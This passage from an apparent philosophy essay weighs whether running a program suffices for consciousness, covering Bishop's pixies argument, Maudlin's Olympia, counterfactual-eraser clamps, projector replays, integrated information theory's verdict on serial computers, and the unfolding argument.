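Chalmers admits that his account isn't perfect, since an impossibly large system of that kind would still technically qualify and he thinks it shouldn't. His condition about regions may also be too strict, because ordinary computers often move values between places in memory. The two-table method does this on a small scale, since the current value of x is in table A at one tick and in table B at the next. We can treat those two places together as the region for x, but a computer that moves data more freely would need a looser rule.

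Kanai and Ma also require an implementation to work across the range of inputs and disturbances for which the computation is defined. For consciousness, they add that the states must be the system's own, meaning that each must make a real difference to how the system responds to a disturbance. The rock meets neither requirement, because it gets only one run right and the difference between a and b exists only in Putnam's labels.

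### Bishop's reply

Mark Bishop, a computer scientist, thinks these conditions require the wrong thing. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) begins with a machine that Turing described, a wheel that clicks through three positions unless somebody applies a brake. A lamp comes on at one of the positions. If we don't know whether the brake will be on, a diagram of the machine's behaviour has to branch at every position. If we know that the brake will stay off, the branches disappear, and over seven ticks the machine goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and 1.

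Bishop applies this to a robot that is supposed to be conscious because of the program it runs. While it is switched on, the robot receives a definite series of inputs and goes through a definite series of states. Once we know the inputs, its program reduces to a list of states. An object such as a rock can match any such list, so if going through those states makes the robot conscious, rocks are conscious too. In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop compares these supposed minds to pixies in every physical object. He finds that absurd and concludes that no computation is enough for consciousness. He still held this view nearly two decades later in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (2020), which uses a digital milometer in place of the rock.

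To answer Chalmers, this argument needs a further premise, that only the states a system actually goes through can affect what it experiences. Even if we know that nobody will touch the brake, it is still there and would stop the wheel if somebody applied it.

Bishop defends that premise with a series of robots. The first, R1, has a complete program and is looking at a red square. An engineer finds a point where the program could have branched, deletes a step that the robot doesn't take, and repeats this until no branches are left. The result, R2, can only go through the one list of states. The same procedure works on the two-unit circuit. A run with the input at 1 uses four of its eight rules, and deleting the other four one by one leaves a cycle that no input can change.

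If R1 vividly experiences red and R2 experiences nothing, the experience must fade or vanish somewhere in the series between them. But neighbouring robots in the series differ only by a step that neither takes. Bishop thinks it implausible that deleting such a step could change what a robot experiences.

According to Bishop, Chalmers responds that R2 has lost its sensitivity to input and behaves like clockwork. Bishop replies that sensitivity can't be what matters. If a fault in the connection to R1's camera left the image of a red square permanently in its memory, R1 would report a red square whatever was in front of it. But its program would be intact and would receive the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same too.

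The broken connection is a weaker case than Bishop needs. R1 no longer responds to what is in front of the camera, but the program would still respond if somebody changed the image in its memory to a blue circle. Chalmers says much the same about a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. Stimulating their visual cortex would still change their state in complicated ways, so they haven't become clockwork. The fault removes only R1's responses to the outside world, whereas the deletions also remove its responses to internal interventions. Agreeing that the fault makes no difference to R1's experience therefore doesn't commit one to agreeing that the deletions make no difference.

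The deletions themselves are harder to answer. Chalmers can say that, by his conditions, R2 no longer implements R1's program. Those conditions determine which systems carry out which computations, but they don't explain why experience should depend on carrying out a computation in this demanding sense. While R1 looks at the red square, it takes exactly the same steps as R2, so it is unclear why responses it doesn't use on that run should matter to what it feels. Chalmers acknowledges that the philosopher Tim Maudlin has pressed a similar point about connections that do nothing on a particular run, and leaves it for separate treatment.

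## Whether pathways that are never used can matter to experience

Premise 2 makes a person's present experience depend partly on pathways that carry no signals at the time. *Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) describes an imaginary machine that shows how odd this is. Unlike Bishop's robots, which lose their unused options one deletion at a time, Maudlin's machine starts with no options and gains them from equipment that never moves.

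Maudlin's argument aims to show that three claims, each of which a computational functionalist has reason to accept, contradict one another. It doesn't depend on finding the machine too strange to be conscious. For all Maudlin knows, water pipes or windmills and old beer cans could have toothaches, since it is no easier to understand how neurons could produce them. His argument therefore avoids the charge of incredulity that simplicio came to accept about the paper Simone.

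### Three claims

- **Sufficiency.** For any conscious state, such as a toothache, there is a program and a starting tape such that any machine running that program on that tape has the toothache while it does so.
- **Necessity.** A system has the toothache only if it is carrying out a nontrivial computation. A device that does the same thing whatever its input is doesn't qualify.
- **Dependence on activity.** If two systems go through exactly the same physical activity over some period, they have the same experience over that period, or both have none.

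Maudlin calls the claim about activity the supervenience thesis. He supports it by noting that a toothache happens at a particular time, and that stimulating someone's brain produces an experience then and there. Intelligence is different because it depends largely on what a person could do, so someone can be intelligent while doing nothing clever. Maudlin needs only a modest consequence of the thesis, that placing an inert object near a system, with no causal contact between them, can't give the system an experience or take one away.

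### Building Olympia

Maudlin then asks how little a machine could physically do while still running the program. He rules out tricks like Putnam's labels by requiring real physical states and real physical changes between them. The construction goes as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary machine, Klara, that runs the program. Klara can be made of anything, but Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as big as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty.
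2. Find out which trough Klara visits at each step when it runs on the chosen tape, and put the troughs in that order. If Klara visits a trough twice, put a second trough at the later position and connect the two with a pipe, so that they fill and drain together. Given a map of the changes, Klara still runs the same program, but on this run it simply moves along the row.
3. Replace Klara with an arm that travels along the row. A hose on the arm fills the troughs that Klara would have filled, and the arm knocks open the drains of those that Klara would have emptied. The arm makes every change correctly but takes no notice of what the troughs contain.
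4. Put a float in each trough and latch it at the level the water will have when the arm gets there. The arm releases the latch as it passes. On the chosen run, the float is already at the right level, so it stays still.
5. Beside each trough, put a copy of Klara in the state that Klara would have reached at that step, with a wooden block jamming its gears. Run a chain from the block to the float. If the water is at an unexpected level, the float moves and pulls out the block, the copy starts running, and another chain stops the arm.

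The complete machine is called Olympia. Its state at any moment is the state of whichever copy is running or, while the arm is moving, the state Klara would have been in at that trough. On the chosen tape, the arm completes the whole run by itself. On any other tape, the arm runs until it reaches the first difference from the chosen tape, and then a copy takes over in the correct state. Olympia therefore does what Klara would do on every possible tape.

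A small Olympia for the two-unit circuit would step through the recorded states (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0), with a spare circuit ready at each one. If the input changed to 0 at (1,1), the spare there would take over and stay at (1,1), as the original circuit would. If the input stays at 1, the spares do nothing.

### The contradiction

Suppose Olympia runs on the chosen tape. The sufficiency premise implies that it has a toothache. But the copies' gears don't move and the chains are slack, so only the arm, the water and the latches are active.

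Suppose someone disconnects the copies and runs the machine again. The activity is the same, so by the claim about activity there should be a toothache again. But the arm on its own does the same thing whatever is on the tape, so by the claim about necessity there can't be a toothache. At least one of the three claims must be false.

Removing a huge amount of clockwork might seem bound to change something, so Maudlin gives two smaller examples. In one, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy without touching them. If a copy ever started, the metal would jam it, so Olympia no longer runs the program. In the other, the chains slowly rust over many runs until they would snap if a float pulled them. If alternatives matter to experience, the toothache stops when the chains become that weak, although nothing else about the run has changed.

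A functionalist might reply that Olympia's activity is different when its alternatives are different. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball table. Removing some pins that the ball never touches changes what would have happened after a different launch, but the ball still takes the same path, and a physicist would explain that path in the same way.

Maudlin recommends giving up sufficiency, and with it computational functionalism. He still allows that a silicon or hydraulic brain might be conscious if its parts sent each other signals as neurons do. Olympia matches a brain only at a more abstract level, where two parts count as connected if one would have affected the other, even if nothing passes between them.

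If we give up necessity, we have to allow that the arm alone could have a toothache, and then it is hard to see why a recording couldn't have one too.

Giving up the claim about activity has an awkward consequence for brains. Suppose two perfect recordings of a person's brain show the same neurons firing at the same times, but after the first recording somebody cut a synapse connecting neurons that didn't fire in either. A functionalist who thinks it matters what the brain would have done in other circumstances would have to allow that the person might have been conscious only during the first recording.

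Maudlin thinks this would also weaken a popular argument for conscious machines. In that argument, engineers replace a person's neurons with silicon chips one at a time, and it seems absurd that the material carrying the signals should matter. The argument assumes that experience depends on the pattern of activity. If a dangling piece of metal can stop a toothache without changing that pattern, we have little reason to be confident that replacing nerve fibres with copper wire would preserve experience.

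*Re: Implementation*, a reply on a mailing list, accepts that claim for human brains but rejects it for Olympia, because Maudlin had to go to such great lengths to design the machine. The evidence for the claim does come from brains, and nobody will ever build an Olympia, but the cut synapse raises the same problem in an ordinary brain.

### A replay that does nothing

Olympia's moving parts are so simple that one can reasonably doubt whether they do enough for consciousness. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) avoid this difficulty in *Does neural computation feel like something?* by starting with a network that works normally. They simulated five neurons in a ring, each receiving signals from the three before it. Two input nodes stood for the pathway from the eyes. Green light switched on both nodes and made all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switched on at most one node, and only one neuron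 fired.

They recorded the voltage of every neuron during the response to green light, then replayed the recording with a simulated voltage clamp. Physiologists use voltage clamps on real neurons. The clamp continually compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects the current needed to correct any difference. Here each neuron's target was its own recorded voltage.

| Light during the replay | What the clamp did | What the neurons did |
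|---|---|---|
| None | Supplied the current that both input nodes would have supplied | Fired as they had for green |
| Red | Supplied the current missing from one node | Fired as they had for green |
| Green | Injected no current | Fired as they had for green |

With green light, the neurons excite one another just as they did the first time. But they can no longer respond differently to red light, because the clamp would correct them. Gidon and colleagues therefore call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". If consciousness requires the alternatives, switching on the clamp could reduce or abolish the network's experience of green without changing anything its neurons do. The idle clamp removes alternatives from an otherwise intact network, whereas the idle machinery in Olympia adds them to an arm that has none.

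Glasses that made every light look green would also produce the same activity, but they would leave the network able to respond to other signals. On a functionalist view, therefore, only the clamp threatens the experience.

Gidon and colleagues compare the clamp to a device the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. The device would force a man named Jones to do something wrong if he changed his mind, but he goes ahead on his own, so the device never acts. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. If each of Jones's neurons had a clamp instead, a functionalist may have to say that he acted voluntarily but with diminished consciousness, or none.

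Gidon and colleagues use five simulated neurons as a stand-in for whatever computation a reader thinks is enough for consciousness, so readers don't have to think that the five neurons themselves are conscious. The simulation confirms that the clamp injects no current when the neurons receive the same input again, as expected from how a clamp works, and the rest of the argument is a thought experiment.

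In a living brain, the clamp would almost always have to intervene. Gidon and colleagues acknowledge that it would have to cancel the new noise in each neuron and restore the recorded noise, which means injecting current. But a simulated Simone can be completely deterministic if the computer stores her random numbers and reuses them. A programmer could then add a routine that compares each simulated neuron with a log and corrects any difference. During an identical run, the routine would make comparisons but never change a value.

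### Computing under a projector

*Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* (Muhlestein, 2013) makes the boundary between computing and replaying even harder to find. Its example is Woody, a man whose scanned brain runs on a huge grid of identical cells. Each cell has a lamp and can detect the lamps of its eight neighbours. At each tick, a cell turns on if exactly three neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise turns off. These are the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and a large enough grid can perform any computation an ordinary computer can.

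The experimenters give Woody input that represents the scent of roses and ask whether he is conscious and whether he smells anything. He answers yes to both. They film the lamps during this run, then reset the grid and repeat the run while projecting the film onto it. The projected pattern lines up exactly with the lamps, so every cell calculates the same result as before, and Woody gives the same answers.

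But Woody has lost his alternatives, because if a cell turned off where the film was bright, its neighbours would still detect the projected light. An input checker that switched off the projector when anything unexpected arrived would restore his alternatives. So would experimenters who had promised to switch it off before changing the input and could be relied on to do so, but then Woody's consciousness would seem to depend on whether they would keep that promise.

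Unlike the idle clamp, the projector affects the detectors during the run by shining light on them. A functionalist could say that this makes the activity different. To keep the amount of light the same, Muhlestein halves the brightness of the lamps and has the projector supply the rest. The cells' detectors would then respond as before. Some of the light still comes from a different source, so the clamp is a cleaner test of whether unused alternatives matter.

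Muhlestein's example better shows how gradually computing can turn into replaying. If the experimenters disconnect a cell's lamp, or even switch the cell off completely, the projector still gives the neighbouring cells the right signal. By doing this to more and more cells, they would eventually turn the computer into a screen, with no obvious point at which it stopped computing.

One could object that the same reasoning would show that multiplication isn't a computation either. Muhlestein replies that a replay of 6 × 7 gives 42 just as well as the original calculation does. In Woody's case, nobody disputes the answers, and the disagreement is about whether experience accompanies them. Muhlestein concludes that a purely computational account of consciousness is unsatisfactory.

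Bruno Marchal proposed the idea of projecting a recording onto a computer. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* credits him with independently discovering the related movie-graph argument in 1988.

### Replies that look at what the parts are doing

A system's readiness for other inputs usually goes together with activity in which its parts affect one another. The thought experiments separate them:

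| System | Ready for other inputs | Parts affect one another as in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Yes | Yes |
| Network with an idle clamp | No | Yes |
| Olympia on the chosen tape | Yes | No |
| Wind-up brain | No | No |

Several replies to Maudlin rely on the difference between Olympia's activity and Klara's. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that Olympia isn't computing because its input doesn't actively cause what it does. A full trough affects what Klara does next, whereas Olympia's arm moves along regardless. The water does hold each float in place, which keeps the substitute copies from starting, but that isn't the same as driving the arm.

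This seems a good reason to deny that Olympia has Klara's toothache. But it doesn't apply to the network with the clamp, because there the green light does cause the neurons to fire. If meeting Barnes's condition is enough, the network can be conscious without alternatives. But if the network also needs alternatives, the idle clamp still makes a difference that we can't explain.

*Olympia and Other O-Machines* accepts that Olympia computes but classes it with Turing's O-machines, which get some of their answers from an outside source in a single step. The view depends on where someone could intervene in a machine's basic operations, and it treats reproducing a fixed series of changes as a different kind of operation from working them out, so facts about Olympia needn't apply to ordinary Turing machines. But a functionalist who accepts this view has to revise the sufficiency claim, since running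 the right program would no longer be enough on just any machine.

Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, accuses Maudlin of misunderstanding the difference between an algorithm and an actual computation. An algorithm covers every possible input, while an actual computation deals with only one. If consciousness depends on the actual computation, perhaps it doesn't need the algorithm's unused branches. But one still has to explain how an actual computation differs from a replay.

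### Counting only the alternatives in active parts

Kanai and Ma keep the requirement for alternatives but count only those carried by parts that are active during the actual run. In a machine that simulates the two-unit circuit, the memory location for y holds a value that the machine reads and rewrites at every tick. Changing that value would change what happened next, so the location carries an alternative and also helps to produce the actual run. Kanai and Ma describe Olympia's arm as the idle part of Maudlin's machine, but the arm is active and the copies of Klara are idle. Their reply still works if applied to the copies, which can't give Olympia the alternatives it needs because they do nothing.

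Their reply works less well for the clamp. Since the clamp injects no current, perhaps we should ignore it and ask what the five neurons would do by themselves. They would respond normally to red light, and switching on the clamp would make no difference to their experience. But Kanai and Ma also require a conscious system to respond to interventions in the right way, and while the clamp is on, it would immediately correct any change to a neuron's voltage. By that test, the clamp removes the network's alternatives even though it injects no current.

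The reply works only if idle parts can neither add nor remove alternatives. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, offers a way to defend this rule. He describes the problem as a mismatch between consciousness, which depends on activity, and computation, which seems to depend on structure, including inactive structure. On his solution, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, and extra structure isn't required.

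A wine glass is fragile because of its material and structure, so it remains fragile when packed in foam, even though it would no longer break if dropped. Similarly, the five neurons could keep their own dispositions even though the clamp would stop those dispositions from showing. This reasoning also gives a sensible answer about Olympia, because attaching a copy of Klara doesn't give the arm itself any new dispositions.

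But a version of the puzzle remains inside the active parts. If an engineer deletes one of y's unused rules from the two-unit circuit, as in Bishop's argument, y goes through the same states, but its dispositions have changed. The deleted rule may have been a few transistors inside y that carried no signal on this run. Whether the engineer changed an active part or removed an idle one then depends on how finely we divide the circuit. Kanai and Ma treat the choice of scale as an open problem.

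The division is even less clear when a part is silent. A machine can read a stored 0 at every tick, which makes the 0 part of the calculation. If the rule also counts a silent neuron as active because other neurons would have responded to its spikes, it includes a great many unused pathways. But excluding silent neurons leaves out much of what distinguishes one brain state from another.

### Doing without the alternatives

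St Jules (2022), in *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, finds it unphysical that a neuron that doesn't fire, and whose disappearance would leave the brain's activity unchanged, could affect what somebody experiences or whether they experience anything. Removing the neuron is a real physical change, so "unphysical" is a little strong. But it is hard to see how a difference that affects nothing else during a run could affect the experience.

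One response drops the requirement for alternatives and requires actual signalling instead. On this view, a brain is conscious because its parts affect one another in the right pattern. The network with the idle clamp still qualifies, but the wind-up brain doesn't, because each of its neurons follows its own log and is unaffected by the others. Olympia doesn't have Klara's experience, because an arm moving past troughs is nothing like the activity inside Klara.

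Maudlin thinks functionalists were right to look beyond behaviour to the causal process that produces it. He thinks computationalism loses this insight by giving weight to machinery that plays no part in that process. He allows that what the system would have done in other circumstances can matter, as long as the system's physical activity directly supports those alternatives.

In a thought experiment by Arnold Zuboff, engineers cut the connections between a brain's neurons, attach a cartridge to each neuron that makes it fire at the right moments, and scatter the neurons across the universe. The firing pattern stays the same, but no neuron affects another, so a view that requires actual signalling can deny that the scattered neurons are conscious. Maudlin points out that computationalists can deny it too, because the neurons no longer depend on one another as the program requires.

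Signalling is hard to explain without making all the alternatives relevant again. On a simple counterfactual account of causation, neuron A made neuron B fire only if B wouldn't have fired without A. With the clamp on, B would have fired anyway, so on this account A didn't make it fire. Gidon and colleagues therefore rely on a mechanistic account, on which A makes B fire through the physical process that connects them.

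That seems reasonable, because backups cause the same problem in everyday life. If someone breaks a window with a stone, that stone caused the break even if a friend was waiting to throw another. Silent neurons that usually inhibit others are a harder case. When one stays quiet, its neighbour may fire as a result, although no signal has passed between them. We can say the silence mattered because it affected what actually happened. This makes some counterfactuals relevant, but not pathways that would only have mattered in a different run.

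Another response is to accept that recordings can be conscious. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* asks whether playing back the whole recorded history of a computation is meaningfully different from computing it. Anyone who answers no can give up the necessity claim, and the clamp and projector cases are then no longer a problem. But as Muhlestein points out, the same answer would seem to make Olympia's arm and Bishop's trivial machines conscious, and even a rock on Putnam's labelling. Requiring the recording to drive separate physical parts through the right states would exclude the rock, but the view would be little easier to believe, because Zuboff's scattered neurons would still meet that condition.

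### Neurons that could have fired

Integrated information theory (IIT) supports premise 2 much more directly, because it bases consciousness on a system's power to affect itself, which includes what the system would do from states it isn't in. Gidon and colleagues explain that a brain could therefore have a high value of phi, the theory's measure of consciousness, even if all its neurons were silent, as long as they could still affect one another. If someone disabled the silent neurons, the brain's activity would stay the same, but the brain would lose the powers on which its consciousness depended.

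According to Gidon and colleagues, IIT also implies that the idle clamp greatly reduces consciousness. They don't count the clamp as part of the network, because it reacts much faster than a neuron and responds to tiny changes in voltage. But it restricts what the neurons can do, which simplifies how they can affect one another. They find this implication as counterintuitive as the functionalist result, but they don't consider it a formal problem for IIT, because the theory ties consciousness to what a system is, and the clamp changes that even when the system does exactly the same thing.

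IIT therefore contradicts Maudlin's claim about activity. Its supporters can still say that experience depends entirely on the brain's present physical condition, because that condition includes silent neurons and any device that would interfere with them. But they have to accept that a person's experience could change even if the activity of their neurons did not.

An experiment on this prediction would need to compare neurons that happen to be silent with neurons that can't fire. An experimenter could show someone a picture that leaves a patch of visual cortex quiet, then disable just that patch, for instance by cooling it. Another option in animals is optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a flash can stop them from firing. If only activity matters, disabling neurons that were already silent shouldn't change the experience, but according to IIT it should.

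It is hard to test whether disabling inactive neurons changes the experience. If the neurons really weren't affecting anything, the rest of the brain goes through the same activity, and the subject gives the same report. Asking later doesn't help, because the memory also comes from that activity. An unchanged report therefore can't refute IIT. If the report does change, the neurons must have been affecting something after all, perhaps through an occasional spike, and someone who believes that only activity matters can explain that result too.

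A person whose neurons were all under idle clamps would still press the button for green light at exactly the usual moment, so the button press can't show whether their experience has changed. The perturbational complexity index can't settle the matter either, because a brain's capacity to respond and its activity usually change together. Evidence for IIT's prediction would probably have to be indirect, and come first from the theory's success on questions that reports can settle.

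### Premise 2 without the wind-up brain

The LessWrong reply appeals to unused channels to argue that a simulation lacks something a brain has. But Maudlin's example of a cut synapse is about a brain. If it is absurd that cutting an unused synapse could change what Simone feels, then premise 2 is doubtful even for brains. Someone who objects to simulations therefore can't accept Maudlin's claim about activity and also insist that unused channels are essential.

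The main reason for accepting premise 2 was that it explains why a wind-up brain wouldn't be conscious. Requiring actual signalling explains this just as well, and has the advantage of giving the same answer whether or not an idle clamp is present. Responding correctly to new inputs would then be good evidence that a system isn't a recording, but wouldn't be part of what makes the system conscious.

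Rejecting premise 2 wouldn't show that the simulated Simone is conscious. The physical activity in a computer is very different from the activity in a brain, and Maudlin's argument is meant to show that running the right program isn't enough for consciousness. Someone who denies that the simulation is conscious could stop appealing to unused channels and rely on the feedback that actually occurs.

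Someone who wants to keep premise 2 can follow IIT and accept the strange consequences. They then need a reason to think the simulation's alternatives are of the wrong kind, since a faithful simulation responds to every new input as the modelled brain would.

Kanai and Ma's rule about active parts gives no such reason, and may even favour the serial machine. Much of a brain's ability to respond to a different picture depends on neurons that are silent while it looks at this one. In the two-table procedure, the processor reads the value of every unit at every tick, including the zeros, and the same processor would calculate any other run. A program that skips idle synapses loses some of this advantage. Anyone using the rule against a serial machine would have to argue that a single processor working for all the neurons in turn is the wrong sort of active part.

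## Whether a simulated loop is a causal loop in the computer

On the physical reading of premise 4, a serial simulation of Simone isn't conscious, because its numbers affect one another only through a processor, whereas her neurons act on one another directly.

### The two-unit circuit in memory

The two-unit circuit has a wire from y to x and a wire from x to y. Suppose a serial machine runs the circuit by the two-table method. It has memory locations for the old and new values of x and y, another for the input, and a working register, the place inside the processor that holds the number it is working on. From (0,1) with an input of 1, one tick of the circuit takes five steps:

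| Step | What the processor does | Working register afterwards | Change in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads old y | 1 | None |
| 2 | Writes the register to new x | 1 | New x becomes 1 |
| 3 | Reads old x | 0 | None |
| 4 | XORs the register with the input | 1 | None |
| 5 | Writes the register to new y | 1 | New y becomes 1 |

The new state, (1,1), is correct, but the machine has no wire between x and y. Each influence goes from memory to the register and back to memory. The register stands in for the wire from y to x during steps 1 and 2, and for the wire from x to y during the remaining steps. Flipping the register after step 1 makes x wrong, and flipping it after step 3 makes y wrong. In a simulation of Simone, the same processor would stand in for every synapse in her brain.

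The computer contains feedback, since its processor and memory affect each other. But the parts of its memory interact only through the processor, whereas neurons in the brain connect directly to many other neurons.

The effect of changing a stored value also depends on when it is changed. If someone sets old y to 0 before step 1, new x becomes 0, just as it would in the circuit. If they do it after step 1, the change has no effect, because the machine has already read the value and will later overwrite it. In a simulation of 86 billion neurons, each stored value would sit unused nearly all the time while the processor worked through the others.

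Still, changing y at the start of a round reliably changes x, and that change to x then affects y in the next round. This is a physical fact about the machine, and it holds even if, as Simplicio complains, the digits might equally well be interpreted as a weather forecast. The hub and the dependence between x and y are both real, so we need a principle for deciding which matters to consciousness.

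### How IIT assesses a system

IIT offers such a principle. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) explains that the theory starts from the essential properties of experience and specifies what kind of physical system could have them. "Physical" here means having cause-effect power, the capacity to affect things and be affected by them. The theory identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure of the system that has it.

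Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, give five properties of experience that they consider self-evident, and match each with a requirement on physical systems:

| Experience | What a physical system needs |
|---|---|
| Exists for whoever has it | Its parts must affect one another, and not only things outside |
| Has structure, such as a red triangle on the left | Its parts must have effects in combination as well as singly |
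| Is specific, and differs from other possible experiences | Its present state must make some past and future states likelier than others |
| Is unified | Dividing it must destroy some of its causes and effects |
| Has one definite content and speed | Only one set of parts counts, at one scale of space and time |

Phi measures how unified a system is. To calculate it, one works out what the system would do from its various possible states, then how much this would change if the connections between two groups of parts were cut, for every way of dividing the system. The cut that makes the least difference determines phi, because a system that can be cut without making any difference is really two systems.

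The two-unit circuit shows roughly how this works. With the input held at 1, the circuit always goes from (0,0) to (0,1). Suppose we cut the wire from y to x and feed x random signals instead. Now x is as likely to be 1 as 0, so the probability of reaching (0,1) falls from 1 to ½. The loss is

log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit.

Cutting only the wire from x to y also loses 1 bit, and cutting both wires loses 2. Even the least damaging cut loses 1 bit, so the circuit is irreducible. The full calculation also considers past causes and every combination of parts, but it searches for the least damaging cut in the same way.

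IIT's exclusion rule comes from the requirement that experience have one definite content and speed. Under this rule, among overlapping sets of parts, and among finer and coarser descriptions of them, only the one with the highest phi is conscious, and Tononi and Koch call it a complex. When two people talk, their brains affect each other and so form a larger system with some phi, but each brain alone has far more. The rule therefore implies that there are two conscious people and no third mind made of both. In a small network that Tononi and Koch analyse, five groups of parts each have a phi of 0.19 while the whole has 0.03, so only the groups are complexes.

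The rule applies to grain as well as size, so a coarse description can be the right one if it has more phi than a fine one. Tononi and Koch think the right grain for human consciousness is probably neurons over about 100 milliseconds, rather than molecules over nanoseconds.

IIT explains some facts about brains well. The cerebellum has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but people who lose most of it don't report losing any consciousness. Tononi and Koch point out that it consists of small modules that work largely independently, which should give it low phi. The theory also predicts that if someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibres that join the two halves of the brain, one mind would split abruptly into two at the point where each half had more phi than the whole.

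A less attractive consequence is that a light sensor wired to a single bit of memory has a tiny amount of experience. Tononi and Koch accept this, comparing the sensor to matter one degree above absolute zero, which still contains some heat.

### What happens to phi in a computer

A programmer could calculate phi for the network inside a simulation of Simone and get the same value as for her brain. Tononi and Koch dismiss that value as virtual. A simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer, and they think a simulated brain likewise has no real cause-effect power of its own. They would instead examine the computer's physical parts, such as its transistors. They suspect the computer would break up into many tiny complexes of low phi, each existing at the very fast pace of its clock.

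They attribute this to each component having few inputs and outputs. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), each transistor's behaviour depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the system, whatever program is running, even a flawless simulation of a brain.

The five-step program suggests why the machine as a whole is not a single integrated system. At step 1, the processor is reading old y, and the value of old x makes no difference to anything else, so cutting the connections from old x to the rest of the machine changes nothing at that step. A similar cut is possible at each of the other steps, because most of memory is always idle. The memory and processor together therefore have a phi of zero over a single machine step, though small groups of components inside them may have a higher phi.

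If we look at x and y only at the end of each round, however, they follow exactly the same rules as the circuit, and the sketch of phi gives the same 1 bit. Tononi and Koch allow the exclusion rule to select a coarse grain, so the rule alone doesn't explain why the program's grain should be ruled out.

A defender of IIT needs a further rule about what can be a unit, and *Intrinsic Units* (Marshall et al., 2024) supplies one by requiring that a coarse unit itself be irreducible. The old and new locations for y don't together form a unit, because neither affects the other without the processor. Including the processor would connect them, but x needs the same processor, and IIT doesn't let two units share a part. On this account, the simulated neurons don't qualify as units because they all depend on the same processor.

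In an endnote, Tononi and Koch think that a Turing machine's causal power would lie in its moving head, which follows one of a few instructions at a time. This is the clearest support in the scientific literature for the physical reading of premise 4. Their general argument applies to highly parallel machines too. The supercomputers that run brain-sized networks also consist of components with few connections, and dividing the neurons among thousands of processors would still leave each processor simulating a great many. If Tononi and Koch are right, these supercomputers are no more conscious than a serial machine.

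In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have more phi than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious and compared its experience to staring at a blank wall. Each gate in the grid connects to only a few others, so a computer's low phi must come from how its gates are arranged, not just from how few connections each has. An engineer could also give a computer a great deal of phi by attaching a useless grid to it, which many people reasonably take as a sign that phi measures the wrong thing.

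### A computer that simulates a small network

Tononi and Koch only suspected that a simulating computer would have low phi. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked through an example in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They began with a small target network of Boolean units, which are either on or off. They then designed a basic stored-program computer from the same kind of unit. Like ordinary computers, it keeps its instructions in memory along with its data. With the right program, it simulates the target exactly.

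They then applied IIT to both systems. The target forms a single complex, while the computer breaks up into smaller ones and doesn't reproduce the target's cause-effect structure. According to IIT, the two systems therefore differ in experience despite being functionally equivalent. Findlay and colleagues also show that this conclusion doesn't depend on what the target network does. Reprogramming the computer to simulate a more sophisticated system wouldn't change the result, because the computer's physical organisation would stay much the same.

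This result is stronger than an intuition about paper or silicon, because anyone who accepts IIT's rules can check each step. But it isn't evidence for the rules, and a functionalist can accept every calculation and still conclude that consciousness doesn't depend on phi.

The example is also far smaller than a brain. The number of ways to divide a system in two roughly doubles with each added unit and reaches about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 units, so nobody can calculate phi for a real processor with billions of transistors. Findlay and colleagues are rightly cautious, and write that a computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons in our brain without replicating our experience.

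The result doesn't rule out conscious machines either. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), another defence of IIT, argues that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Tononi and Koch think the same could be true of neuromorphic hardware, whose physical circuits are arranged like networks of neurons. On their view, Simone could survive the move to silicon if each neuron had its own circuit, but not if a processor calculated all the neurons from memory.

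### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Unfolding Argument* that no experiment could show that consciousness depends on feedback in the hardware.

Unfolding replaces a network that has feedback with one that has none but gives the same outputs over a fixed period. Kanai and Ma show how to unfold the two-unit circuit. An engineer builds a new pair of units for each tick instead of reusing x and y. The units y₀ and x₀ feed x₁ and y₁, which feed the next pair, and so on, with each tick's input going to the corresponding pair. Starting from (0,0) with an input of 1, the pairs take the same values as the circuit: (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0). But signals travel only to new units, so no unit acts back on an earlier one.

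Unfolding the loop over four ticks takes ten units instead of two. A brain of 86 billion neurons with 10,000 steps per second would need 8.6 × 10¹⁴ units for each second of life. Unfolding Simone is therefore impractical, but the argument only requires the construction to be possible in principle.

IIT gives the unfolded network a phi of zero. No signals run from later pairs to earlier ones, so cutting the connections in that direction costs nothing. Tononi and Koch had already drawn this consequence in 2014, writing that an unfolded human brain would behave just like us and be a "perfect" zombie. Doerig and colleagues turned the same consequence into an objection:

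1. Scientists find out what people experience from reports and other behaviour.
2. Any network with feedback has an unfolded counterpart with the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment on inputs and outputs can therefore tell the two apart.
4. Scientists can't simply look inside for the feedback and count it as a sign of consciousness, because whether feedback matters is what they are trying to find out.

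Suppose a theory requires feedback for consciousness. If the unfolded network's reports count as evidence of experience, they refute the theory. If they don't count, nothing the network does could refute it, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

The argument applies to Lamme's recurrent processing theory as well as to IIT, and to premise 1. In masking experiments, an unfolded Simone would report the same pictures as the original, even though she would have no feedback for a mask to interrupt.

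### What defenders of causal structure reply

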